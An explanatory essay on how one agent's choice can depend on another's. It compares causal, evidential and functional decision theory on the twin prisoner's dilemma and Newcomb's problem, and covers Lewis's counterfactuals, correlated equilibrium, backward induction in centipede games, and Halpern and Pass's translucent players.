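# How one agent's choice depends on another's, and why that dependence is hard to define

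## What does it mean for one agent's choice to depend on another's?

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and goals should choose among the acts open to it. Game theory studies situations in which several agents choose and each one's result depends on what the others do. In both, the agent compares acts, at most one of which it will take, so it needs some view of what the other agents would do under each. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several accounts of what the others would do. These accounts give the same answers in most ordinary situations, but different answers when agents closely resemble each other or can predict each other.

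The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest case in which they differ. Without communicating, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two players are exact copies of one agent, in separate rooms, with the same information, and they play once. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses these payoffs for two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

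Each copy can reason in two ways. It can treat the twin's act as settled, in which case defecting scores 3 rather than 2 if the twin cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the twin defects, so defecting is one point better either way. Or it can notice that two identical agents with identical information will act the same way. Then the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation, which gives each copy 2, and joint defection, which gives each 1, so joint cooperation is better.

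Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The first holds the twin's act fixed while the agent's own act varies, and the second lets the two vary together. To choose between them, we have to decide whether the twin's choice depends on the agent's, and "depends" has more than one meaning.

### Causal, evidential and counterfactual dependence

B's choice depends *causally* on A's if changing A's act from outside, for example by forcing A to do something else, would change B's choice.

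B's choice depends *evidentially* on A's if learning what A chose changes the probability of B's choice. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A and B) divided by P(A). There is no evidential dependence when P(B) = P(B | A) = P(B | not A).

B's choice depends *counterfactually* on A's if B would have chosen differently had A chosen differently, whatever makes this true.

Suppose Ana in Lisbon and Ben in Oslo, who have never met, each assemble the same bookcase from the same printed leaflet. Anyone who learns that Ana fitted the back panel the wrong way round should think it more likely that Ben did too, since the drawing may be misleading. Ben's choice therefore depends evidentially on Ana's. It does not depend causally on hers, because turning her panel round would not change his bookcase. Whether Ben would have fitted his panel differently if Ana had depends on what we imagine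 causing the difference. He would not have if Ana had a moment of clumsiness, but he would have if the printer had used another drawing. The wording of the question doesn't settle which to imagine. The twins are in much the same position as Ana and Ben, except that they share all their reasoning and are never clumsy.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) use calculators to distinguish three kinds of relation. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the display. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the match is a coincidence, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one. The hard case is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly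 sure that the other shows the same number. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a distinct relation, called subjunctive dependence, between systems that compute the same function.

Fourny (2018), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, separates causal from counterfactual dependence using the case of players who decide at the same moment, too far apart to influence each other, but whose decisions may still be correlated. He equates counterfactual dependence with statistical correlation, so he takes it to be symmetric, meaning that if a later choice depends on an earlier one, the earlier depends equally on the later. The bookcase example is evidence against equating the two. Ana's mistake is evidence about Ben's however we imagine that mistake having been different, but the counterfactual is true on only one way of imagining it. Fourny's second point still holds. The independence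 of the players is an axiom of rational choice theory, the standard economic account of choice, and a theorist can drop it while still assuming that people have coherent preferences and pursue them.

### What three decision theories ask about an act

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all rank acts by expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by a probability and adds up the results. The theories differ in which probability they use.

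A follower of causal decision theory asks which physical act would cause the best outcome. She assigns probability p to her twin cooperating, and since nothing she does affects the twin, she uses the same p for both acts. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so she defects whatever p is.

A follower of evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news to learn of, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. Against an exact twin, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so he cooperates. The match need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who will do the same as the agent 90% of the time. Against that opponent, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

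Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, supposing that the output changes everywhere the procedure, or an accurate model of it, is running. Her twin runs the same procedure, so she compares a payoff of 2 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, and she cooperates. She does this even though one of the two outputs she considers is mathematically impossible.

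On the twins, then, evidential and functional theory agree. They part over correlations of a cruder sort. In a well-known imaginary case, a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A person who follows the plain version of evidential theory will abstain, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Followers of the other two theories smoke. As Yudkowsky and Soares put the difference, a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning, whereas a twin or a predictor does something very like it. (Evidential theorists have refined versions on which the agent smokes, at the price of changing what she does elsewhere.)

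### Newcomb's problem inside the prisoner's dilemma

Most of the debate about these theories has centered on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

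In the evidential calculation, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth $11,000. In the causal calculation, the agent can no longer change whether the opaque box contains the million, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, held that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same puzzle. In his version of the dilemma, from *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), each prisoner can take a visible thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. If both take the thousand, each ends with $1,000. If neither does, each ends with $1,000,000. If only one does, he ends with $1,001,000 and the other with nothing. These payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

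Three facts describe the situation from one agent's side. I can take a thousand. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it. I get the million if and only if you do not take your thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts, but there I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will not take my thousand.

Lewis closes the gap between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma in stages. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the result of some process that could support one. The obvious such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of the agent's predicament to see what it does. Lewis allows replicas made of atoms, bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and they can be more or less accurate.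 The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that person is the other prisoner.

The last stage may look like a cheat, because a fellow prisoner is a far worse guide to my behaviour than Newcomb's predictor. But Lewis calculates that causal and evidential reasoning recommend different acts even if the agent thinks the predictive process is only slightly better than chance. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Let p be the average of the agent's confidence that the process gets him right if he takes the thousand and his confidence that it gets him right if he leaves it. The two kinds of reasoning recommend different acts whenever p is above (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 when r is one thousandth.

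The payoffs in the table above split up in the same way. Defecting adds 1 to a player's score whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation adds 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. To check this, let a be the probability that the other defects given that I defect, and b the probability that the other cooperates given that I cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth a + 3(1 − a) = 3 − 2a, so cooperating is worth more exactly when a + b is above 3/2, that is, when their average is above 3/4. Below the threshold, even an evidential reasoner defects. Lewis calls prisoner's dilemmas the most down-to-earth versions of Newcomb's problem. That is fair for his own payoffs, but with stakes as close together as 1 and 2, two strangers would have to be quite alike before the theories recommended different choices.

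Lewis treats the two puzzles as the same and gives one answer to both. He would take the thousand in one and defect in the other, however alike the players were and however certain they were of deciding alike, because the other's act would be the same whatever he did. Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis missed the lesson of his own argument. He imagines an exact double of himself in another half of the universe. If Leslie threw stones, the double would have to throw them too. Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throws. He grants that this is not real causation, but says it is just as good for getting things done. If he wants a bird killed in the double's half of the universe, he need only throw a stone in the right way in his own.

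Lewis can accept that Leslie's throw is conclusive evidence of the double's throw, but he cannot accept that if Leslie had kept his hands in his pockets, the double would have done the same. Whether he is entitled to reject this counterfactual depends on what makes counterfactuals of this kind true.

### Closest worlds, and why Lewis keeps the past fixed

Counterfactual sentences differ from ordinary "if" sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" may well be false. The first is about what to believe if we learn that Oswald wasn't the killer, while the second is about what would have happened if he hadn't killed Kennedy.

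The dominant account of the second kind comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and Lewis (1973). A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and an A-world is a possible world where A is true. The counterfactual "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in the A-worlds most similar to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) states this with a selection function f, which takes a world w and a supposition A and returns the set of A-worlds closest to w. The counterfactual is true at w if C holds in every world in f(w, A). If A is already true at w, the set contains only w. Stalnaker adds that the set never contains more than one world, so at least one of "the twin would have cooperated" and "the twin would not have cooperated" is always true. Lewis allows ties for the closest world, so on his account both can be false.

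None of this settles which worlds are closest. Lewis at first relied on the everyday notion of overall similarity, and the philosopher Kit Fine produced a counterexample in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. Yet a world in which he presses it and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The closest worlds are those that, in descending order of importance:

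1. avoid large and widespread violations of the actual laws of nature;
2. match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations of law.

Once the exact match ends, approximate resemblance to the actual world matters little or not at all. The second small miracle in the failed-wire world produces only approximate resemblance, so the holocaust world is closer to the actual world.

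The ranking also rules out what philosophers call backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed act to different earlier causes of it. Take a twin who in fact defects, and suppose that she had cooperated. Either her past was different, perhaps back to the moment of copying, with no break in the laws, or the past was the same until a tiny miracle in her brain tipped the decision. The second world is closer, because preserving a long stretch of exact match ranks above avoiding one small miracle. In that world nothing has changed in the other room, so the other twin still defects. Getting her to cooperate too would take another miracle. On Lewis's account, the twins' choices are therefore counterfactually independent, and his defence of defection stands.

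Lewis arrived at the ranking by looking at which counterfactuals people find true and adjusting the weights to fit. That is a reasonable way to describe ordinary usage, though exceptions remain. Suppose someone declines to bet on a coin, the coin lands heads, and a friend says "if you had bet heads, you would have won." The remark seems right, yet it keeps fixed a chance event that came after the choice. In the case of the twins, there is no agreed judgement to fit. Leslie and Lewis give the same sentence opposite truth values, so a ranking fitted to one man's judgements can hardly correct the other's.

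### Whether causal theory was counterfactual theory all along

If counterfactuals follow causal influence, as Lewis reads them, then causal and counterfactual dependence may be the same thing. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that they are different, and that an agent should go by counterfactual dependence. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow answers three objections that Hedden raises to going by causal dependence.

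In the first case, you want a window broken and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw too, your rock will deflect theirs and break the window instead. Because your throw would cause a good result, causal theory might seem to favor throwing, even though it would be a waste of effort. Gallow replies that causal theorists meant influence, or whether your throwing affects whether the window breaks, rather than whether your throw causes the break. Here you have no such influence, since the window will break either way. In the second case, you simply enjoy going for a walk. An act cannot cause itself, so causal theory seems to leave out the enjoyment. But causal theorists assign value to the act and its circumstances together, so the walk is included.

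The third objection matters more for the twins. You must take one of two bets on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are nearly certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

If you take A, then Q is almost surely true and you win a dollar. If you take B, then Q is almost surely false and you lose one. Yet the laws and the distant past seem to be beyond your influence, and B pays $9 more whether Q is true or false. Hedden concludes that causal theory recommends B, and that this counts against the theory. Gallow answers that the recommendation depends on how you read the counterfactual. Some theorists hold that if you had bet otherwise, the microscopic past would have been very slightly different. On their view, you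 can influence the payout, and you should take A. Others follow Lewis and hold that a small miracle would have occurred. On their view, you should take A if you think the probability that you will take it is above 9/11, and B if you think it is below. On either reading, Hedden's own theory gives the same advice as Lewis's.

Gallow also shows from the texts that the founders of causal decision theory either stated it in counterfactuals or accepted such a statement of it, so he seems to be right about the history. But we cannot learn much about the twins from his reconciliation. He considers an agent who took both boxes against a perfect predictor and asks what would have happened had she taken one. Many people can hear this question in two ways, each with a true answer. On the first reading, the predictor would have foreseen her choice and she would be rich. On the second, the predictor would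 still have expected her to take both and she would have nothing. Gallow says that causal theorists need the second reading, which holds everything fixed except the choice and whatever it causally influences. Because the reading is defined that way, the counterfactual cannot serve as a separate test of whether to hold the twin fixed. Someone who thinks we should act on the first reading is therefore given no reason to change their mind.

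### What to hold fixed when only one act is possible

The twins are harder than the bets in one respect. A small miracle in one brain is at least easy to picture, and it does what Lewis needs because people are physical things that can malfunction. But Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment, where the procedure will select exactly one of the acts on its list.

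Each way of supposing the other act then has a problem. An evidential reasoner with an accurate enough description of the situation gives the act she won't take probability zero, so probabilities conditional on that act are undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. She can avoid this by restoring some uncertainty, but it has to be the right kind. Suppose she is nearly sure to take a poor act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck her circuits. Given that she takes the best act, she has probably been damaged, and she may rate the act badly for that reason. Her rating would then depend on what would explain the act, although she wanted to know what would follow from it.

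A causal reasoner avoids this by supposing that her act is set independently of its causes, so that she can vary it while holding her twin's fixed. But she is then evaluating a situation in which two identical deterministic procedures, given identical inputs, return different outputs. Soares and Fallenstein object that she has kept the causal facts and ignored a logical one. A defender of Lewis will reply that a miracle allows for this difference, because the supposed act departs from the procedure and the twin has not departed from it. That reply is consistent, but it treats cooperation as a malfunction. An agent who is deliberating wants to know what would happen if her deliberation worked properly and led her to cooperate.

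The same problem arises whenever one agent predicts another. Suppose a predictor has read an agent's program and built her model of the agent from it, and we ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the program stays the same, the supposition is contradictory, because the program would have to return an output that it does not return. If the program is different, the predictor read a different program, and we can hold her prediction fixed only by supposing that she misread it.

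## Why does game theory hold the other players' choices fixed?

Game theorists face the same question whenever they ask whether a player could have done better, and they build their usual answer into a definition. In a game, each player has a list of strategies, and every combination of strategies, one for each player, gives each of them a payoff. A strategy is a *best response* if nothing else on the player's list would pay more against what the others are doing. A combination is a *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, if every strategy in it is a best response to the rest. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, write the condition for player i as

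pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every strategy tᵢ on player i's list,

where sᵢ is the player's own strategy, s₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's, and pᵢ is the player's payoff. The same s₋ᵢ appears on both sides, and that is where independence enters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation pays each player 2. It is not an equilibrium, because the row player gets 3 by defecting while the column player keeps cooperating. Joint defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. No other combination is an equilibrium. The twins want to compare 2 with 1, but both players have to switch to get from joint cooperation to joint defection, and under the definition of equilibrium, only one player can switch at a time.

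### Independence as a rule about beliefs

A player can be rational in an ordinary sense without holding the other players' choices fixed. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, starts from the idea that a choice is rational if it is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. By this standard, a player who believes the other will do whatever she does is rational to cooperate, and anyone who disagrees has to find fault with her beliefs.

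The usual complaint about beliefs that link an opponent's choice to the player's own is that they violate independence. Bonanno states independence as a restriction on beliefs. The strategies a player thinks her opponent may be choosing must stay the same whether she supposes that she cooperates or that she defects. The restriction applies to what she believes, whether or not it is true. Bonanno imagines a player whose opponent is really a computer that copies her move. She would do best to cooperate, but if she believes that the other player will defect whatever she does, she can rationally defect. Similarly, someone who wants hot water is not irrational to turn the tap marked "hot" if they don't know that a plumber has swapped the labels.

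Most formal models of games include the restriction implicitly. Such a model lists possible states of the world and records what each player does and believes in each. It doesn't specify what would happen if a player did something else, so it isn't enough to determine whether she chose well. The standard definition of rationality, which Bonanno traces to the game theorist Robert Aumann, fills this gap by evaluating every alternative using the beliefs the player holds when she makes her actual choice. In 2006 Oliver Board replaced this with explicit counterfactuals. He found that the two definitions agree when players believe in independence. Without that belief, Board's definition allows a rational player to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, as Bonanno shows with an example.

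### Why correlation does not rescue cooperation

Players can respect this restriction and still make correlated choices. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Meeting at the east café is worth 2 to the first friend and 3 to the second, meeting at the west café is worth 3 and 2, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. They agree to toss a coin that both can see, then go east on heads and west on tails. Each averages 2.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the other will follow it. In the only equilibrium where both randomise independently, each averages 1.2.

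Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974. According to Forges and Ray's retrospective, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, which takes its title from his paper, his new step was to add outside states of the world to the description of a game. For example, a device could draw a combination of strategies from a probability distribution that all the players know, and show each player only her own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player, after seeing her part and considering anything it reveals about the others' parts, expects to gain by doing something else.

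Suppose such a device tells both prisoners to cooperate or both to defect, with equal probability. A player who is told to cooperate knows that the other was told the same, so she expects 2 if she obeys. If she disobeys, she expects 3, because the other will still follow his instruction. Changing the probabilities doesn't remove this incentive. As in the causal calculation for the twins, she gains a point by defecting however likely it is that the other was told to cooperate, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect for certain.

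The player infers something about the other player from what she heard, but nothing more from how she acts on it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, then removed the device. He assumed that the players start with the same probabilities and differ only in their information, and he proved that if they all maximise expected payoff in every state, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. He let "information" include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* sets out the proof, in which the key inequality again compares a player's strategy with an alternative while holding the others' strategies fixed.

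Aumann's framework allows for twins with the same genes and history who are certain to choose alike. It still classes their cooperation as irrational, because each of them, on finding that she is about to cooperate, could score 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. The theorem therefore cannot be used to argue for independence, because Aumann's test of rationality already assumes it.

### What should a player make of a surprise?

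In these examples, no player sees what the others have chosen. When players move in turn, each sees the earlier moves, and her next choice depends on how she interprets them. A short *centipede game* shows the difficulty. Players A and B alternate, and on each turn the player can either take, which ends the game, or pass. A's payoff is listed first.

| Move | If the player takes | If the player passes |
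|---|---|---|
| 1, by A | 2, 1 | B moves |
| 2, by B | 1, 4 | A moves again |
| 3, by A | 4, 3 | 3, 6 |

*Backward induction* solves the game by starting from the last move. At move 3, A takes, because taking gives A 4 and passing gives A 3. B foresees this, so B takes at move 2, getting 4 rather than the 3 that would follow from passing. A foresees that too, and takes at move 1, getting 2 rather than 1. Both players would have done better if they had reached move 3, whatever A did there.

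A strategy in such a game is a complete plan that specifies what the player does at every point where she might have to move, including points that the plan itself rules out. If A plans to take at once and B plans to take at move 2, their plans are in Nash equilibrium even if A also plans to pass at move 3, since play never gets that far. Backward induction is stricter because it requires an equilibrium both in the whole game and in what remains of it at each later move. Apt and Simon show that only one combination of plans meets this standard if no player is ever indifferent between outcomes that are still possible on her turn. They add that critics sometimes cite backward induction's odd result for centipede games as an objection to it.

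Suppose that A passes at move 1. Let p be the probability B then assigns to A passing again at move 3. Passing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p, to B, and taking is worth 4, so he gains by passing if p is above 1/3. Backward induction set p at zero because a rational A takes at move 3. But by the same reasoning a rational A would have taken at move 1, and she did not. Pacuit and Roy, who discuss a three-move game with other payoffs, offer two explanations for such a pass. Either the player who passed made a mistake, or she doubted either that her opponent was rational or that he expected her to make the last move that backward induction predicts. On both explanations, rationality was not common knowledge between them.

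A can think about this before she moves. If q is the probability that B will pass, then passing now and taking at move 3 gives her an expected payoff of 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. That is more than the 2 she can take now if q is also above 1/3. So she may have a good reason to pass if she expects it to make B doubt her good sense. But if B works this out, he will see that her pass was clever, expect her to take at move 3, and take at move 2 after all, in which case she should not have passed.

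### Aumann's theorem and its critics

Aumann (1994) proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Aumann's model, as Apt and Simon present it, each state of the world specifies a full plan for every player. Each player knows her own plan but may be unable to tell some states apart. She is rational if, at each of her moves, there is no other plan that she *knows* would give her a higher payoff from that point on. This requirement is weak, since a player still counts as rational if she thinks another plan is very likely to be better but doesn't know that it is.

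The proof also works backward from the last move. In any state where rationality is common knowledge, A must plan to take at move 3, because she would know that passing would give her less. B knows that she is rational, so he knows she plans this, and he must plan to take at move 2. A knows his plan, so she takes at move 1. The premise is consistent, because a model with a single state, in which everyone follows backward induction, satisfies it.

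In such a state, A takes at once. B knows this, so he knows that he will never move. Aumann still tests B's plan for move 2, using the knowledge B has in that state. B therefore remains certain that A would take at move 3, even while he considers a situation that could arise only if A had not taken at move 1, as he was certain she would.

Ken Binmore had objected to this kind of reasoning in 1987. He argued that to say what a rational player does, we need to know what would happen if she did something else, and that the other players might well stop thinking her rational if she did. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey of the dispute, lists Binmore, Dov Samet and Robert Stalnaker among those who concluded that the standard models are incomplete. Another group, including Cristina Bicchieri, Kaushik Basu and Bonanno, found common knowledge of rationality itself problematic or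 even inconsistent in games with successive moves.

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2001), Halpern recalls a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann and Stalnaker stated contradictory theorems. Aumann's was that common knowledge of "substantive" rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker's was that it does not. Both had valid proofs, apparently from the same definitions. A player is substantively rational if, for every point at which she might have to move, she would act rationally if play reached that point. Halpern showed that the two men interpreted "if play reached that point" differently.

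He showed the difference by adding a selection function to Aumann's model. For each state and each point in the game, the function gives the nearest state in which play reaches that point. On Stalnaker's reading, we judge B's plan for move 2 by what B believes in the nearest state where A has passed, and there he may have lost faith in her. Aumann's theorem holds again if we add a condition on the function. When a player supposes that play has reached some point, he may consider possible only those ways the others could play from there that he already considered possible in the actual state. So when B supposes that A has passed, he can rule out possibilities, but he cannot start to suspect that she will pass again.

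In the centipede game above, common knowledge of rationality still leads A to take at once on Stalnaker's reading, as on Aumann's, provided that supposing a pass leaves the players' later plans unchanged. If A passed in a state where rationality was common knowledge, the nearest state in which play reaches move 2 would be the actual one. B would still know that A would take at move 3, so he would take at move 2. A would know this, so she would know that passing got her 1 instead of 2, and a rational A would not pass. But on Stalnaker's reading, common knowledge of rationality no longer settles B's plan for move 2. He may plan to pass, as long as A does not know that he does. Knowledge in these models is never mistaken, so B cannot know that A will take at move 1 and then see her pass. He can be surprised in that way only if we replace common knowledge with common belief, which may be false.

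With other payoffs, the result of play changes too. Let taking pay 2 each at move 1, 1 each at move 2 and nothing at move 3, and let a final pass pay 3 each. The players now want the same thing, and backward induction gives them 3 each. But suppose that if A passed at move 1, B would conclude that she was erratic and think her less than one-third likely to pass again. He would then take 1 at move 2 rather than risk getting nothing. A knows this, so she takes 2 at move 1. Each player gets 2 instead of 3, even though it is common knowledge that both would act rationally at every move, given what they would believe there.

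Halpern's condition on successive moves works much like Bonanno's restriction on simultaneous ones. Under both, a supposition about what one player did may not introduce new expectations about what another will do. Halpern's condition also resembles Lewis's small miracle, which lets one twin cooperate while everything else stays as it was. On Aumann's reading, A's pass is an isolated lapse from which B should learn nothing about her. Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* confirms that backward induction needs little beyond that. Each player has to know that the others are rational at later moves, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. Learning nothing from a pass is reasonable if it was a slip of the finger, but this is harder to accept in a long centipede game where the same player has passed ten times.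 The lack of influence between simultaneous choices can't justify it either, because B sees A's pass and it plainly affects what he believes.

Fourny questions a different assumption in backward induction, that a player may treat the moves already made as given. In his example, a baker, Peter, can hand Mary a loaf, and Mary can then pay or walk off. Not paying is worth 2 to her and paying is worth 1. Under backward induction, Peter foresees that she would not pay, so he keeps the loaf. Fourny argues that Mary should reason that Peter anticipated her decision, so if she were not going to pay, she would not have the loaf. She therefore pays, and the trade goes ahead. The fact that many customers pay when nobody could make them only weakly supports this reasoning, because honesty or habit would also explain it. Another difficulty is that Mary, with the loaf already in her hand, has to regard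 not paying as inconsistent with having it.

### The case for independence, and what it assumes about the players

The case for holding the others' choices fixed is much stronger when the moves are simultaneous, because nothing one player does can affect another before he has chosen. Bonanno quotes Stalnaker and the philosopher William Harper, who both regard this independence as part of what it means to describe a situation by a payoff table.

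The table itself supports them. If the column player could see the row player's choice before making his own, he would have four strategies instead of two, since he could cooperate whatever she did, defect whatever she did, copy her or do the opposite. The prisoner's dilemma gives him only "cooperate" and "defect". A player who expects him to change his act when she changes hers seems to credit him with a strategy that he does not have. If there is a leak between the rooms, the objection runs, we should describe a different game. (Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, keep the table and instead let players believe that a change of strategy might show.)

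This is a good argument against influence between the players. It does not rule out a common cause, and game theorists already accept common causes when they describe what one player thinks about two others. Bonanno quotes an example of Aumann's in which players 1 and 2 went to the same business school, and player 3 does not know what the school teaches. Player 3 can sensibly expect the two to act alike, although neither affects the other. Bonanno asks why player 1 should not think the same about herself and player 2. He concludes that it might be far-fetched for her to believe that player 2 will do as she does, but it need not be irrational.

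A defender of independence can answer that player 1 knows what the school taught her and that, once she has allowed for it, she learns nothing more about player 2 from her own choice. This reply works if something influenced her choice but not his, such as her temperament, private news or a passing mood. Game theorists usually have such players in mind, strangers with separate histories who happen to meet in a game, and independence is a fair approximation for them.

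The answer also depends on whether the player has already chosen. In Aumann's models a player knows what she has chosen, so any other act is contrary to fact. Bonanno cites philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, who hold that someone still deliberating cannot have beliefs about which act she will choose. For her, "if I cooperate, he will cooperate" is an ordinary conditional about an open question, like the Oswald sentence that begins "if Oswald didn't". She can accept it without supposing that she has any power over him. Spohn's *dependency equilibria* allow joint cooperation on the ground that a common cause may link the players' acts. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that if the acts are independent, such an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the kind used for players with incomplete information.

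Exact copies have no separate histories, so a defender of holding the other player's choice fixed can't appeal to them. Everything that went into one twin's choice, including her deliberation, also went into the other's. A twin may know every fact about her upbringing and character that she shares with the other and still not know what she will do until she has finished thinking. When she finds out, she also learns what her twin will do.

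## What if changing your choice would change the other player's?

Two large firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, r, and being sued brings a heavy penalty, p, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which suing is defection. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, whose members might leak it. Suppose one firm expects its rival to hold off, but thinks that if it decided to sue, the rival would find out with probability ε and sue in return. Suing then brings r − εp on average, and holding off brings zero, so the firm should hold off if εp is greater than r. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 100, a 2% chance of a leak is enough to make holding off the better choice.

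Halpern and Pass, who give this example, call such players *translucent*. In standard game theory, players are opaque, meaning that if one switched strategies, the others would keep theirs. Individuals can be translucent too, if they fear that guilt over a planned betrayal will show in their faces.

A defender of independence will say, as before, that a game with leaks is a different game and that we should include the leaks as moves. Halpern and Pass reply that this is hard, because we would have to specify how likely each leak is, how players respond to it, how they respond to leaks about those responses, and so on without limit. It would also be unclear what a player "intends" to do if any leak can make her revise her plan. Halpern and Pass instead leave the game as it is and describe what each player believes would happen if she changed her choice.

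### States, beliefs and a selection function

Halpern and Pass start with the usual kind of model, in which each state specifies every player's strategy and beliefs. The beliefs are probabilities over the states, and each player is always certain of her own strategy and beliefs. They then add a selection function f, much as Halpern did to Aumann's model. For a state ω, a player i and a strategy s′, f(ω, i, s′) is the state that would result if i switched to s′ in ω. Player i must be using s′ in the resulting state, and if she was already using it in ω, the state must stay the same. Otherwise f is unrestricted. If a switch would set off a chain of reactions, f gives the state where they settle down.

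To evaluate a switch, the player takes each state she considers possible, moves to the state that f assigns to it, and averages her payoffs there using her original probabilities. If s is her present strategy, P(ω) is the probability she gives to state ω, and u is her payoff, she is rational when, for every alternative s′,

Σ P(ω) u(s, others' strategies in ω) ≥ Σ P(ω) u(s′, others' strategies in f(ω, i, s′)).

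Suppose a player in the standard prisoner's dilemma is certain that both players are cooperating. If f leads from that state to the one in which she alone defects, she expects 3 from switching and should switch. If f leads to the state in which both defect, she expects 1 from switching and should stay.

When f never changes the other players' strategies or beliefs, Halpern and Pass recover the ordinary theory. The strategies consistent with common belief in rationality are then exactly the *rationalizable* ones. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others' strategies, where those strategies are themselves best responses to some belief, and so on. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is rationalizable.

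### Which strategies remain if any reaction is possible

Halpern and Pass next allow any selection function but assume *common counterfactual belief of rationality*. Under this assumption, every player is rational. Each player also believes that the others are rational and would still be rational if she switched, that they hold the same belief about everyone else, and so on. She doesn't have to believe that she would be rational herself after switching, since the switch might be a mistake.

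They prove that the strategies consistent with this assumption are the ones that survive a process of elimination. One strategy *minimax-dominates* another if its worst payoff is higher than the other's best payoff. We delete every strategy that another minimax-dominates, recalculate the best and worst payoffs using the remaining strategies, and repeat until no strategy is minimax-dominated. The surviving strategies are called *minimax rationalizable*.

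A player cannot justify a minimax-dominated strategy by any belief about how the others would react, because switching to some other strategy would be better for her even if they reacted in the worst possible way. She can justify any strategy that is not minimax-dominated by believing that the others are now doing what is best for her and would respond to a switch with whatever is worst for her.

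In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperation yields at most 2 and defection yields at least 1, so the theorem does not rule out cooperation. It does not rule out defection either, so every outcome remains possible. If we also assume that the players know each other's strategies, we can rule out one player cooperating alone, because she would know she was getting 0 and could get at least 1 by defecting. That leaves joint cooperation and joint defection.

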